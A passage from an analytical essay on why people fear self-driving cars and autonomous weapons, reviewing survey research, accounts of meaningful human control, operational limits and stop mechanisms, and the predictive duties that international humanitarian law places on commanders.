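Psychologists studied what makes a hazard frightening long before driverless cars. Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on how risky they were and on other qualities, such as how new they were. In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic reported that most of these qualities fell into two groups. A hazard scores high on the first, "dread", if people feel they can't control it, did not choose it, and might die from it in large numbers. The second, "unknown", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their harm, or poorly understood by science or by the people exposed to them.

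Perceived risk depended mainly on dread. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 hazards, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings followed expected deaths much more closely.

If the same is true of autonomous machines, explaining them will help less than you would expect from the argument from ignorance. Telling the guest about the crumbs makes the vacuum cleaner less unknown, while giving her an off switch adds to her control, which is classed as part of dread. People still dread landmines even though they understand how they work.

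Unpredictability probably contributes to both groups, because it is hard to control something without knowing what it will do next. Slovic compared average ratings of different hazards, so his results don't show how one person's fear of one machine changes as she learns more about it.

### Self-driving cars

In January 2025, 61 per cent of American drivers told AAA, the American Automobile Association, that they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, down from 66 per cent a year earlier, according to F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that only 13 per cent would trust one. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives the margin of error as 4.4 points. If the previous year's survey had a similar margin, the margin on the difference is about 6 points, so the 5-point fall may be due to chance.

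More recent surveys measure comfort instead of fear. In February 2026, 71 per cent of 5,119 American adults said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Britons were the most uneasy, at 73 per cent, in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*.

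People who have ridden in such a car are much more comfortable with the idea. In Pew's survey, 40 per cent of them would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 American adults at about the same time and also counted people who were only somewhat comfortable. By that measure, 72 per cent of those who had ridden in one would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 per cent of those who had not.

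People who are already comfortable with driverless taxis are more likely to take a ride, so the greater comfort among riders doesn't show that fear comes from ignorance. Out of every 1,000 people in Batur and Pendyala's survey, about 70 had ridden, of whom 50 were comfortable. Of the 930 who had not, about 195 were comfortable. This means about one in five comfortable people had taken a ride, compared with about one in 38 of the rest. If comfortable people were nearly eight times as likely to take a ride, the survey would have given the same result even if no ride had changed anyone's mind. That is plausible, because few people who dread driverless taxis will order one.

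Rides probably change some minds. In a Cox Automotive survey, 83 per cent of people who had ridden in a robotaxi said their view of autonomous vehicles had improved, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). But we can learn little from this about how a ride would affect people who refuse to take one. Researchers could find out more by offering free rides to a random half of a large group and later comparing the views of everyone in both halves, including those who turned the offer down.

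Even if rides reduce fear, they may not do so by teaching passengers about the car's inputs. A passenger learns that the car got her home, but not what its sensors can detect in fog or when it will ask a remote office for help. Getting home gives her some evidence about the outcome of the next ride, though it hardly helps her predict what the car will do at any given junction.

The trend over time also doesn't fit the argument well. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars fell among licensed drivers who knew at least something about vehicle automation, even though robotaxis became available in several cities during that period. People may have become less comfortable as they learned more about the cars, especially if the news was about crashes.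 Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that the share of drivers who were afraid also rose in AAA's annual survey, from 55 to 68 per cent in 2023.

Comfort with automated trains and subways rose over the same six years. This may be partly because trains are more predictable, since passengers know exactly where a train can go. But it may also be because trains don't share their tracks with cyclists and driverless metro lines have run for decades.

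The AAA Foundation also asked drivers about their concerns, and malfunction was the most common at every level of automation. People can worry that a car's brakes or software will fail without thinking the car has desires.

### Autonomous weapons

Few people have any experience of autonomous weapons, so their answers to survey questions depend heavily on how the questions describe the weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that a majority of Americans opposed "killer robots", as she recalls in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), an article on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva. Another political scientist, Michael Horowitz, repeated a version of her question but gave some people reasons to favour the weapons, such as protecting American soldiers. Support was considerably higher among those people.

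Carpenter criticised this design. Horowitz replied, in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that politicians would give people such reasons in a real debate. He added that a plain question mixes views on autonomy with views on weapons, since someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too. His experiment suggests that people weigh their objections against the benefits. It doesn't show what the objections are, because a weapon that protects soldiers is no more predictable than one that doesn't.

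In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested three possible objections to autonomous weapons: that they are prone to accidents, that it would be unclear who was responsible for the harm they did, and that automated killing is undignified. According to *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*, a summary by the researchers' institute, Peace Research Center Prague, people generally opposed the weapons at first but quickly came to favour them when the machine was less likely than a human-operated system to misidentify its target. Mentioning responsibility or dignity had little effect.

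The same researchers, with Anja Dahlmann, later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded in similar ways to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three.

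Much of the opposition therefore seems to depend on how often people think the machine will make mistakes. But an error rate measures reliability, not predictability. To test the argument from ignorance, researchers could describe two weapons that each misidentify 2 per cent of targets. One errs only in fog, while the other errs for no reason anyone can discover. If people preferred the first, that would show they care about predictability, which the earlier experiments could not detect.

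The weak effect of mentioning dignity is also hard to interpret. People may not care much about dignity, or they may already have been thinking about it when they read that a machine would decide whom to kill, so the reminder added little.

The largest recent survey suggests that opposition is milder than campaigners often assume. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries published in 2021, 61 per cent of people opposed autonomous weapons. The wording may explain some of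 the difference, because Jungherr and colleagues asked about a defensive system on a battlefield, about as favourable a setting as such a weapon could have.

In Jungherr and colleagues' survey, people who saw greater risks in AI, including a loss of control over their lives, were slightly more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some people may regard AI as dangerous and conclude that their own country can't do without it. Believing that AI is generally beneficial was by far the best predictor of support.

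### When ignorance is a real danger

People can have good reason to fear a machine even when it is unpredictable only because they don't know its inputs. Suppose a driverless car stops for pedestrians 999 times in 1,000, and fails the other time because low sun hides the pedestrian from its cameras. An engineer can explain the failure afterwards from the car's log, but the pedestrian has to decide beforehand whether to step out. If she can't tell in time whether the sun will hide her, then as far as she knows she has a one-in-1,000 chance of being hit, which is a good reason to be afraid. The pilots of the Lion Air 737 MAX were also unaware of an input that affected their plane, and their alarm was justified.

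Explaining the machine beforehand helps only if people can use the explanation. If the pedestrian knew that low sun affects the car's behaviour, she could wait when the sun is low. Learning that the car's behaviour depends on millions of numbers in a neural network would correct any belief that the car had a will, but she couldn't act on it.

Bystanders are in a worse position than users. They may know much less about a machine than the person who started it, just as a weapon can seem automatic to its operator but autonomous to the opponent. Unlike a pedestrian, a passenger has at least chosen the car and can read the company's instructions. People seem to mind risks much more when they have not chosen them. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones.

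In Batur and Pendyala's survey, only 22 per cent of people would feel comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car, and slightly more, 25 per cent, would feel comfortable riding in one alone. Being a bystander therefore seems to make less difference to comfort than Starr's estimate would suggest. The smallest share, 16 per cent, would feel comfortable sharing a ride with strangers, whose behaviour is also hard to predict.

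*New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for stricter rules, and this may have influenced the questions it chose. Minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns, said 61 per cent. Such requirements would not help a pedestrian predict what a particular car will do, but the car would have to meet a standard its maker did not set. The poll also found that 74 per cent wanted manufacturers to disclose the conditions in which their cars can drive safely, and to keep the cars within them. That would make the cars more predictable, at least to people who read the disclosures.

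### Objections that would survive perfect prediction

Many people would object to an autonomous weapon even if it never made a mistake and its user could name in advance everyone it would kill. In that case, their objection could not come from fear of what the weapon might do. Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, was among those who argued that automated killing violates human dignity. A machine that matches people to a target profile cannot understand that they have lives to lose, so on this view it treats them as mere objects.

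Critics reply that an artillery shell doesn't understand this either, and that soldiers often kill people they hate or never see. Being killed by a cruel soldier is hardly more dignified. The objection to autonomous weapons is more convincing if it concerns the people who decide to use them. A user who knows exactly whom the weapon will kill has in effect chosen to kill him, and she can at least consider him as a person first. If she knows only that it will attack anyone who fits a certain profile, she may predict its behaviour correctly without thinking about any particular victim.

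Jungherr and colleagues measured moral objections of this kind by asking, for example, whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who held these views strongly were clearly less supportive of the fully autonomous weapon. Their views were almost unrelated to their support for the six military uses taken together, so the objection seems to be specific to machines that kill by themselves. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of a person's attitude depends on the strength of her moral conviction and on whether she is concerned with the weapon's inherent nature or its results. Evidence that the weapon makes fewer mistakes may change the mind of someone who objects only to its results, but it doesn't address the objection that a machine should not kill at all.

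Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, traces horror at these weapons to three sources: that machines might have ideas of their own about whom to harm, that no human takes part in the decision, and that the machines know too little to decide well. She largely agrees with the argument from ignorance about the first, since humans design and control these supposed machine minds. But she adds that a weapon can also be horrifying when its user understands it well and it does exactly what the user intended. She argues that people meticulously planned some of the most shocking harms to civilians in current conflicts, and that the AI did as they asked. She therefore thinks a focus on predictability is unlikely to prevent such harms.

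People also object to driverless cars for reasons unrelated to how predictable the cars are. About 85 per cent of the 4,631 Americans in a University of California San Diego study thought that such cars would lead to job losses, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026). People who knew more about the cars were more willing to ride in them, but also more likely to expect harm to jobs and greater inequality.

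### Misplaced trust

Familiarity can also make people less anxious than they should be. Automotive Fleet reports that in AAA's 2023 survey, 22 per cent of Americans expected driver-support systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without any supervision. Those systems require the driver to watch the road, and a driver who was a little afraid of the system would probably watch more carefully.

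Uneventful experience is weak evidence about rare failures. If a driverless car had a serious crash once in every 10,000 rides, it would be far more dangerous than an ordinary driver, yet 99 per cent of people who took 100 rides would never be in a serious crash. Almost all of them would feel they knew what to expect. Schuff and colleagues found that people's sense of being able to predict a program was almost unrelated to how accurately they predicted it, which suggests that such a feeling deserves little weight.

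People who have ridden in a self-driving car are still cautious in some ways. Three in four of the people Batur and Pendyala surveyed wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and those who had ridden in a self-driving car wanted this as much as those who had not. But the riders were about three times as likely as the others to say they would step out more readily in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one.

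That may often be sensible. Rebecca Higgins of the Eno Center for Transportation, a research organisation, told Marketplace that robotaxis generally drive more cautiously than people. The risk is in conditions the rider has never seen. Before the power cut of December 2025, someone who took a Waymo across San Francisco every day would have had good reason to expect it to keep moving through junctions, but those journeys would not have shown her what it would do when the traffic lights went dark.

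## Why human control depends on anticipating effects

Someone can feel at ease with a machine and still have no control over its effects. Suppose a guest in a rented cottage flips an unlabelled switch by the back door. Nothing seems to happen, but the boiler in the cellar goes out. She flipped the switch deliberately, and the boiler would have stayed on if she hadn't, but it would be odd to say that she was controlling the heating. Once the owner tells her what the switch does, she can control the heating, although neither the switch nor the boiler has changed.

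### From control to prediction

The argument that people must be able to predict a machine in order to control it extends this case to autonomous systems:

1. To control an outcome through a machine is to choose whether and how to use the machine because of what it will bring about.
2. A user can make that choice only if she has a sound expectation of the machine's effects.
3. A user who can't form such an expectation therefore controls only whether the machine is on.

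A sound expectation needs a basis in evidence. If the guest had only guessed that the switch worked the heating, she would have been right, but she would have flipped it just as confidently if it had worked the burglar alarm. The expectation can still be uncertain. A doctor who prescribes a drug that works for nine patients in ten is choosing it for its likely effect. It can also leave out some of what the machine does. The owner of a toaster that senses browning controls how brown her toast is without knowing when it will pop up.

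People can be responsible for outcomes they don't control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She can't predict the result, but she knows she is relying on chance, so she can't blame the coin. She also knows both possible results and has chosen to accept either. A commander who launches a weapon with no idea what it will do doesn't even know the possible results. His army could still decide in advance to hold him responsible, but that wouldn't give anyone control over the weapon.

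The claim that control consists in choosing beforehand is the most open to doubt. A sailor can't predict the gusts that will hit her boat in the next hour, but she holds her course by correcting it after each one. To do this, she needs to know what the boat will do in the next few seconds if she moves the tiller. She therefore needs to foresee only what will happen before her next chance to make a correction. Someone launching a weapon that nobody can recall has to foresee what it will do during the whole flight.

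### What the main accounts ask people to know

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British policy. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, base the requirement on two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer signals, without understanding what is going on, doesn't exercise control in any substantive sense. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe someone who sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows little about the consequences.

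Roff and Moyes ask for "predictable, reliable and transparent technology" (quoted in Calvert, *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, 2025). They also want the user to have accurate information about the technology, the outcome sought and the context. Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, explicitly links predictability to control in the podcast *Predictability & understanding technology* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021). He argues that users' judgements about a weapon mean little if they can't anticipate what it will do in a particular place.

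To pass Moyes's test, users have to be able to explain, before they use the weapon, which external conditions will make it apply force. They don't have to be programmers, but in terms of the formula b = f(u, e, s), they need to know which sensor readings, e, lead to an attack. Moyes thinks some weapons that use machine learning would fail the test. If engineers have trained a weapon to recognise tanks but don't know what it responds to, the user can say only that it will attack things that look like tanks, without knowing which features it uses to identify them.

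This strictness is useful because trials support a prediction only for conditions like those of the trials, even if the weapon identified tanks correctly 99 times in 100. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A user could have predicted its answers accurately until someone gave it a photograph of a husky in the snow. Moyes's test would have exposed this problem before use, whereas testing the software on more photographs of the same kind would not.

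Horowitz and Scharre set a less demanding standard, under which users have meaningful control if they make informed, conscious decisions, know enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the attack is lawful, and are properly trained to use a well-designed and tested weapon. They base this standard on existing practice. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, had proposed that commanders should have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre object that soldiers have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. They consider even a fire-and-forget missile to be under control because its trained users know how it works in certain environments and what its limits are.

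Horowitz and Scharre are right that a standard no army has ever met would do little to show what autonomy changes. But existing practice is not always a safe guide. They write that supervised defensive systems, which at least 30 countries had, have operated for decades without raising significant questions about whether they are appropriate. Yet they also cite the 2003 Patriot shootings as a case in which a weapon struck the wrong targets and it was unclear who was accountable.

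### Control without a forecast of each act

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control, based on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under the "tracking" condition, the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system has to understand what it can do and its possible effects, and also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

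A system can meet both conditions even if nobody can predict its individual actions. Suppose a robot lawnmower stops whenever its heat sensor detects an animal, and its owner wants the grass cut without harming hedgehogs. She can't say when or where the mower will stop tonight, but it will stop if a hedgehog crosses its path and carry on if none does, so its behaviour follows her reasons. The engineer who tested it knows how well the sensor works in wet grass and accepts that people will blame her if the mower kills an animal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the view that a human must approve each attack shortly before an autonomous weapon makes it.

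Their account still relies on prediction. The engineer expects the mower to stop for any warm animal in its path, and if she were wrong, the mower would no longer follow the owner's reasons. But the account doesn't require the user to make the prediction. The person who understands the system may be its designer, and then the user might know no more than the guest at the switch, and the system would be under someone else's control.

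However, designers seldom know where people will use their machines. An engineer may know that a machine's sensor misses cold animals such as frogs, while only the owner knows that there is a pond behind the hedge. Unless one tells the other, neither can foresee what will happen there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly address this by giving users a duty to check that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty to make such checks feasible. Their example is a cockpit gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than there is. A crew who know about the error can allow for it, but a new crew who haven't been told could run out of fuel and die.

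They also doubt that military commanders currently meet the tracing condition, which requires one person to both understand a weapon's limits and feel responsible for what it does. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether civilians are present, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether anyone could switch it off at once. A rule that makes the general responsible for all this doesn't enable him to assess it. Control can also fail if the people who understand the weapon's limits don't feel responsible for what it does.

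Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work towards:

- The system has an explicit domain of use, which covers where it ought to operate as well as where it can.
- People and machines have compatible models of each other and of the task, so that each can predict what the other will do.
- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibilities.
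- Records link what the machine does to the human decisions behind it.

The user's and the system's models of who is doing what have to be compatible. For example, if a driver thinks the car is steering while its software operates as if the driver is, the car may go unsteered.

Calvert's framework covers a wider group of people, including those close to the operation, such as users and remote supervisors, as well as designers, regulators and society at large. Calvert also wants safeguards in case one of these people fails. Control can improve over time in this framework, because the user gains experience or because the machine itself learns. The two can conflict, because whenever the machine changes, some of the user's experience becomes out of date. Moyes considers it unacceptable for a weapon to change its target profile after activation, because the user could not have described the new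 profile beforehand. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, expects military commanders to reject self-learning weapons for much the same reason.

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Kwik looked for common features in proposals published between 2013 and 2021 and arrived at five elements: awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon to the task), control of the context, predictability and accountability. Kwik treats predictability as partly dependent on the other elements, because a weapon is more predictable when its users understand it, know the environment and restrict the context in which they use it.

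Researchers are still working out how to measure whether a user has meaningful control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partly automated driving, combines drivers' reports with measurements of their behaviour. The reports alone would not be enough, because in Schuff and colleagues' experiment, how well people felt they could predict a program was a poor guide to how accurately they predicted it.

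### Control by limits

Users who can't find out what a machine will encounter can restrict what it could encounter. The owner of the lawnmower can fence off the pond. Commanders can restrict where and for how long a weapon operates, the types of target it may attack and the number of attacks it may make. Calvert mentions the term "boxed autonomy" for this, and Schraagen's "bounded autonomy" is similar. On warships with automatic guns for shooting down missiles, for example, operators set minimum and maximum values for the speed and approach angle of anything the guns may fire at. But Schraagen notes that the guns will also destroy a friendly aircraft that falls within those limits.

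An invented example shows how much a limit can achieve. Suppose a weapon searches an area for military vehicles of a certain type. The area also contains objects that wrongly match its target profile, such as farm machinery, at an average density of d = 0.02 per square kilometre. The weapon attacks each one it encounters with probability q = 0.1. Over an area of A square kilometres, the average number of wrong attacks is

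m = d × q × A

and the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−m)

where e is about 2.718. Over 100 square kilometres, m is 0.2 and P is about 18 per cent. A rough check gives nearly the same answer: there will be two such objects on average, and if there are exactly two, the chance that the weapon attacks at least one is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. Over 10 square kilometres, P is only about 2 per cent. The commander has cut the risk by almost nine-tenths without learning anything about where the farm machinery is.

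The calculation assumes that the weapon searches the whole area and encounters each object once. It assumes that the objects are scattered independently and with equal density throughout the area, and that attacking one object doesn't affect whether the weapon attacks another. It also assumes that the weapon can keep attacking and that nothing enters the area during the search.

If the objects are not evenly spread, a smaller area may be no safer. Suppose all the farm machinery is in one village that covers 10 square kilometres. The density there is 0.2 machines per square kilometre, so searching the village alone carries the same 18 per cent chance of a wrong attack as searching all 100 square kilometres. This could easily happen, because both soldiers and farmers use roads and buildings.

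The chance of a wrong attack also rises the longer the weapon stays in the area. Suppose the 10 square kilometres contain 0.2 of these objects on average at the start, and another 0.2 arrive every hour. If the weapon stays for nine hours, it will encounter two on average, and the chance of a wrong attack will be back to 18 per cent. If it stays for one hour, the chance will be about 4 per cent.

The commander may not know the density at all. The table shows the chance of at least one wrong attack if the true density is a tenth of the original figure, equal to it, or ten times as high.

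| Wrongly matching objects per square kilometre | Over 100 square kilometres | Over 10 square kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 18% |

A commander who doesn't know which row applies can still say that the smaller area is safer, if it isn't unusually crowded, but she can't say whether it is safe enough. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues therefore want people who assess these weapons to consider how well founded a probability is as well as how high it is, by checking whether relevant data exist, whether the assumptions are valid and whether experts agree. For example, a figure of 2 per cent from last week's survey deserves more weight than the same figure from a guess.

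Limiting a weapon to one attack does little to stop that attack from being a mistake, but it prevents a second. In the worst case in the table, a weapon with no such limit would make two wrong attacks on average, and the chance of it making more than one would be 59 per cent.

Limits also reduce the chance of finding the target. If the vehicle the commander is looking for could be anywhere in the 100 square kilometres, searching 10 of them has a one in ten chance of finding it. She could send the weapon to ten such areas in turn, but the chance of at least one wrong attack would again be 18 per cent. The limit helps her more if she knows roughly where the vehicle is, or if she checks the results of each search before ordering the next. Limits reduce how much a user has to know about what the weapon will encounter, but she still needs some knowledge to set them well.

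If limits on a system make serious harm impossible, its user may hardly need to predict what it will do. Blanchard and colleagues argue that a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable if its actual impact is negligible. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can let it wander freely because it can't do much damage.

### When a stop button is enough

A user who can't predict a machine might still control it by stopping it when it goes wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophes, lists three things such a user needs: enough information to recognise the problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the machine. The Lion Air crew who landed safely had all three, even though they had never heard of the software pushing the plane's nose down.

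Of the things a supervisor needs in order to stop an attack, information is often the hardest to get. A loitering munition diving at the wrong radar looks the same as one diving at the right radar, so she can't spot the mistake by watching. She has a reason to stop the weapon only if she has information that it lacks, for example that this radar stands on an airport roof.

The warning sign also has to come early enough. If the supervisor of a car going at 50 kilometres an hour takes three seconds to notice a mistake and react, the car will travel about 42 metres before it starts to brake. To notice sooner, she needs an idea of what the car should do next, so that she can tell when it is about to do something else. A stop button, like the sailor's tiller, therefore reduces how far ahead she has to predict, but she still has to predict. Schraagen cites a finding that the better the automation,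 the less able people are to take over when they need to.

Stopping an autonomous system can also do harm. Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco because they had stopped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services running without it. People would then be afraid to shut the system down even though they could.

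Recalling a weapon raises similar problems. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted commanders to be able to suspend any attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that a thrown rock could never be called back, and that only modern weapons have let people redirect or abort projectiles in flight. Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 accepts that recall and self-destruct mechanisms are useful but warns against treating them as a substitute for human understanding. A commander who launches a weapon assuming she can recall it is predicting that the radio link will work, even though the enemy will try to disrupt it.

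### Soldiers and artillery shells

Commanders have always relied on people they can't fully predict. Horowitz and Scharre describe a commander who sends a squad into a building to kill enemy fighters. The soldiers may have a fraction of a second to decide whether each person they meet is a fighter or a civilian, and the commander can't know beforehand whom they will shoot. If he still controls the attack, it seems unfair to demand more foresight from the user of an autonomous system.

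Many Western armies encourage this kind of delegation. Under "mission command", which goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, commanders state their intent, the outcome they want and how much risk they accept, and trust their subordinates to decide the rest. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending this approach to autonomous systems. They think the concept of meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and commanders who manage every detail.

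The comparison shows that control doesn't require forecasting every act, but it doesn't show that control is possible without a sound expectation of effects, because the commander has one. He knows how his soldiers have trained, has probably seen them fight before and has told them what he wants. If strangers offered to clear the building, he would have much less control over the result, even if they promised to follow his orders.

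Soldiers can also apply an order to a situation that the commander never considered. If the squad finds a school class in the cellar, the commander can expect the soldiers to hold their fire, because they understand why he sent them. A weapon will hold its fire only if its designers anticipated such a case or it happens to generalise correctly. In their comparison, Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command, depending on the context. A soldier who shoots the children anyway is also personally responsible for it, whereas a machine can't be.

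Still, soldiers aren't always more predictable than machines. Frightened or vengeful soldiers have massacred civilians against orders, and a machine that follows a simple rule, such as a gun that fires only at objects approaching a ship faster than any aircraft can fly, may be easier to predict than a tired recruit. In both cases, control depends on how good the commander's evidence is about what the soldier or machine will do.

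Weapons without autonomy are unpredictable too. A gunner can't say exactly where an artillery shell will land, because wind and small differences between charges affect its flight. But she has tables, based on many test firings, showing how widely shells scatter at a given range, and she can use them to decide whether the target is too close to a hospital. Such a table is harder to compile for an autonomous weapon, because the weapon's errors also depend on what is in the area. The figures of 0.02 and 0.1 in the example would serve the same purpose as the gunner's table, and in a real war someone would have to determine them.

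### Practical judgement and opaque systems

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that experienced people can use a system responsibly even if they can't see how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who can tell from subtle signs what her animal is doing and is likely to do next. Operators would get to know a system as they might a new colleague, and learn to recognise when it is near the limits of its abilities.

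They combine this with a cautious rule that, by default, a commander should not deploy an opaque system. They treat judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and stress use up. She should consider such a system only if she would otherwise run out of the judgement she needs for her other decisions, and if neither a subordinate nor a more transparent system could relieve her. For example, a commander who faces attacks on several fronts at once might let a system shoot down incoming missiles and drones by itself, so that she can concentrate on decisions that put people at risk.

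Handlers can predict animals whose behavior they could never explain, so the comparison shows that people can form sound expectations of a system without understanding how it works. But the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that intuition is trustworthy only where the surroundings are regular enough to learn from and people get plenty of practice with clear feedback. A handler sees the same dog every day and finds out at once whether she predicted it correctly, while the operator of an autonomous weapon may use it rarely and never learn what it hit. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed it, so the operator may also have to relearn how it behaves. They offer no experiment in which experienced operators predicted an opaque system well.

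Their rule also leaves a commander unprepared for surprises. They say that if she has delegated correctly, she should have almost no judgement left at the end of the day, because otherwise she delegated more than she had to. But if the opaque system does something unexpected that evening, she will have little judgement left to deal with it. It would be wiser to keep some in reserve, as commanders do with troops.

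Wood and Rebera say that a user should not deploy a system without a minimal understanding of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be, because she needs that understanding to set sensible limits. They don't claim, then, that judgement can replace prediction. They also warn that the problem is much worse when an opaque system is autonomous as well. If software wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat, a guard who looks at the video can see that he is unarmed. If the same software controls a weapon, its users may be unable to set limits that prevent such a mistake, because they don't know what mistakes are possible, and nobody can stop the weapon if it is out of radio range.

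Practical judgement is more convincing as a way of deciding when not to use a machine. An experienced officer may sense that something is wrong in a village, perhaps because the market is empty on a market day, and hold the weapon back without being able to say what she fears. She can do this without predicting what the weapon would do, because she only has to notice that conditions have changed, so her earlier expectations may no longer hold.

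### Prediction without power

Being able to predict a machine is not enough to control it. A passenger in a car whose brakes have failed on a hill may predict the crash accurately, but she can't prevent it. Hawley warned about the Patriot's automatic mode years before the shootings, but he was a researcher and did not command a battery.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues express this as a rule that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability. A manager who has the final say over whom to hire, but only signs a list compiled by software, has authority without much ability. A driver who may take over at any time, but whose car alerts her at the last second, is in the same position. Both are formally in charge and will take the blame, but better forecasts would help only if they also had the time and the means to act on them.

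## What states have agreed about predictable weapons

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, doesn't explicitly require a weapon to be predictable, but several of its rules require the people who use a weapon to forecast its effects. Since 2014, states have argued in Geneva about whether autonomous weapons need a separate rule.

### What a commander already has to foresee

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, is the fullest statement of the existing rules. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined it, but some of its rules bind them as customary international law.

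Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the treaty requires. Releasing an infectious disease among enemy troops would be one such attack, because the disease would spread beyond their camp. To obey this rule, a commander must know how far a weapon's effects can spread and what will stop them.

The same article prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The commander therefore has to forecast both the harm and the advantage, then compare them. The rule doesn't specify how to treat a small chance of great harm. Suppose a weapon harms no civilians in 98 attacks out of 100 but kills 50 in each of the other two. The commander could count this as one death per attack, the average, or as none, by far the most likely number. If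 the weapon's errors were small and frequent, the two methods would give similar answers.

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and to take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapon to minimise harm to civilians. A commander choosing between a guided missile and an autonomous weapon can compare them properly only if she can forecast the effects of each. She must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which is impossible with a weapon she can't recall.

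Article 36 requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The lawyers who carry out this review have to consider the weapon's effects before anyone has decided where to use it. They can assume that a rifle will work in much the same way in any country, but they can't assume this about software that recognises tanks, because the objects it could mistake for tanks differ from place to place.

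Lawyers judge a commander by what she could reasonably have known when she made the decision, so a surprising result alone does not mean she broke any of these rules. The treaty is clear about what she must do if she expects excessive harm, but less clear if she has no basis for predicting what will happen.

### American policy and the Red Cross proposal

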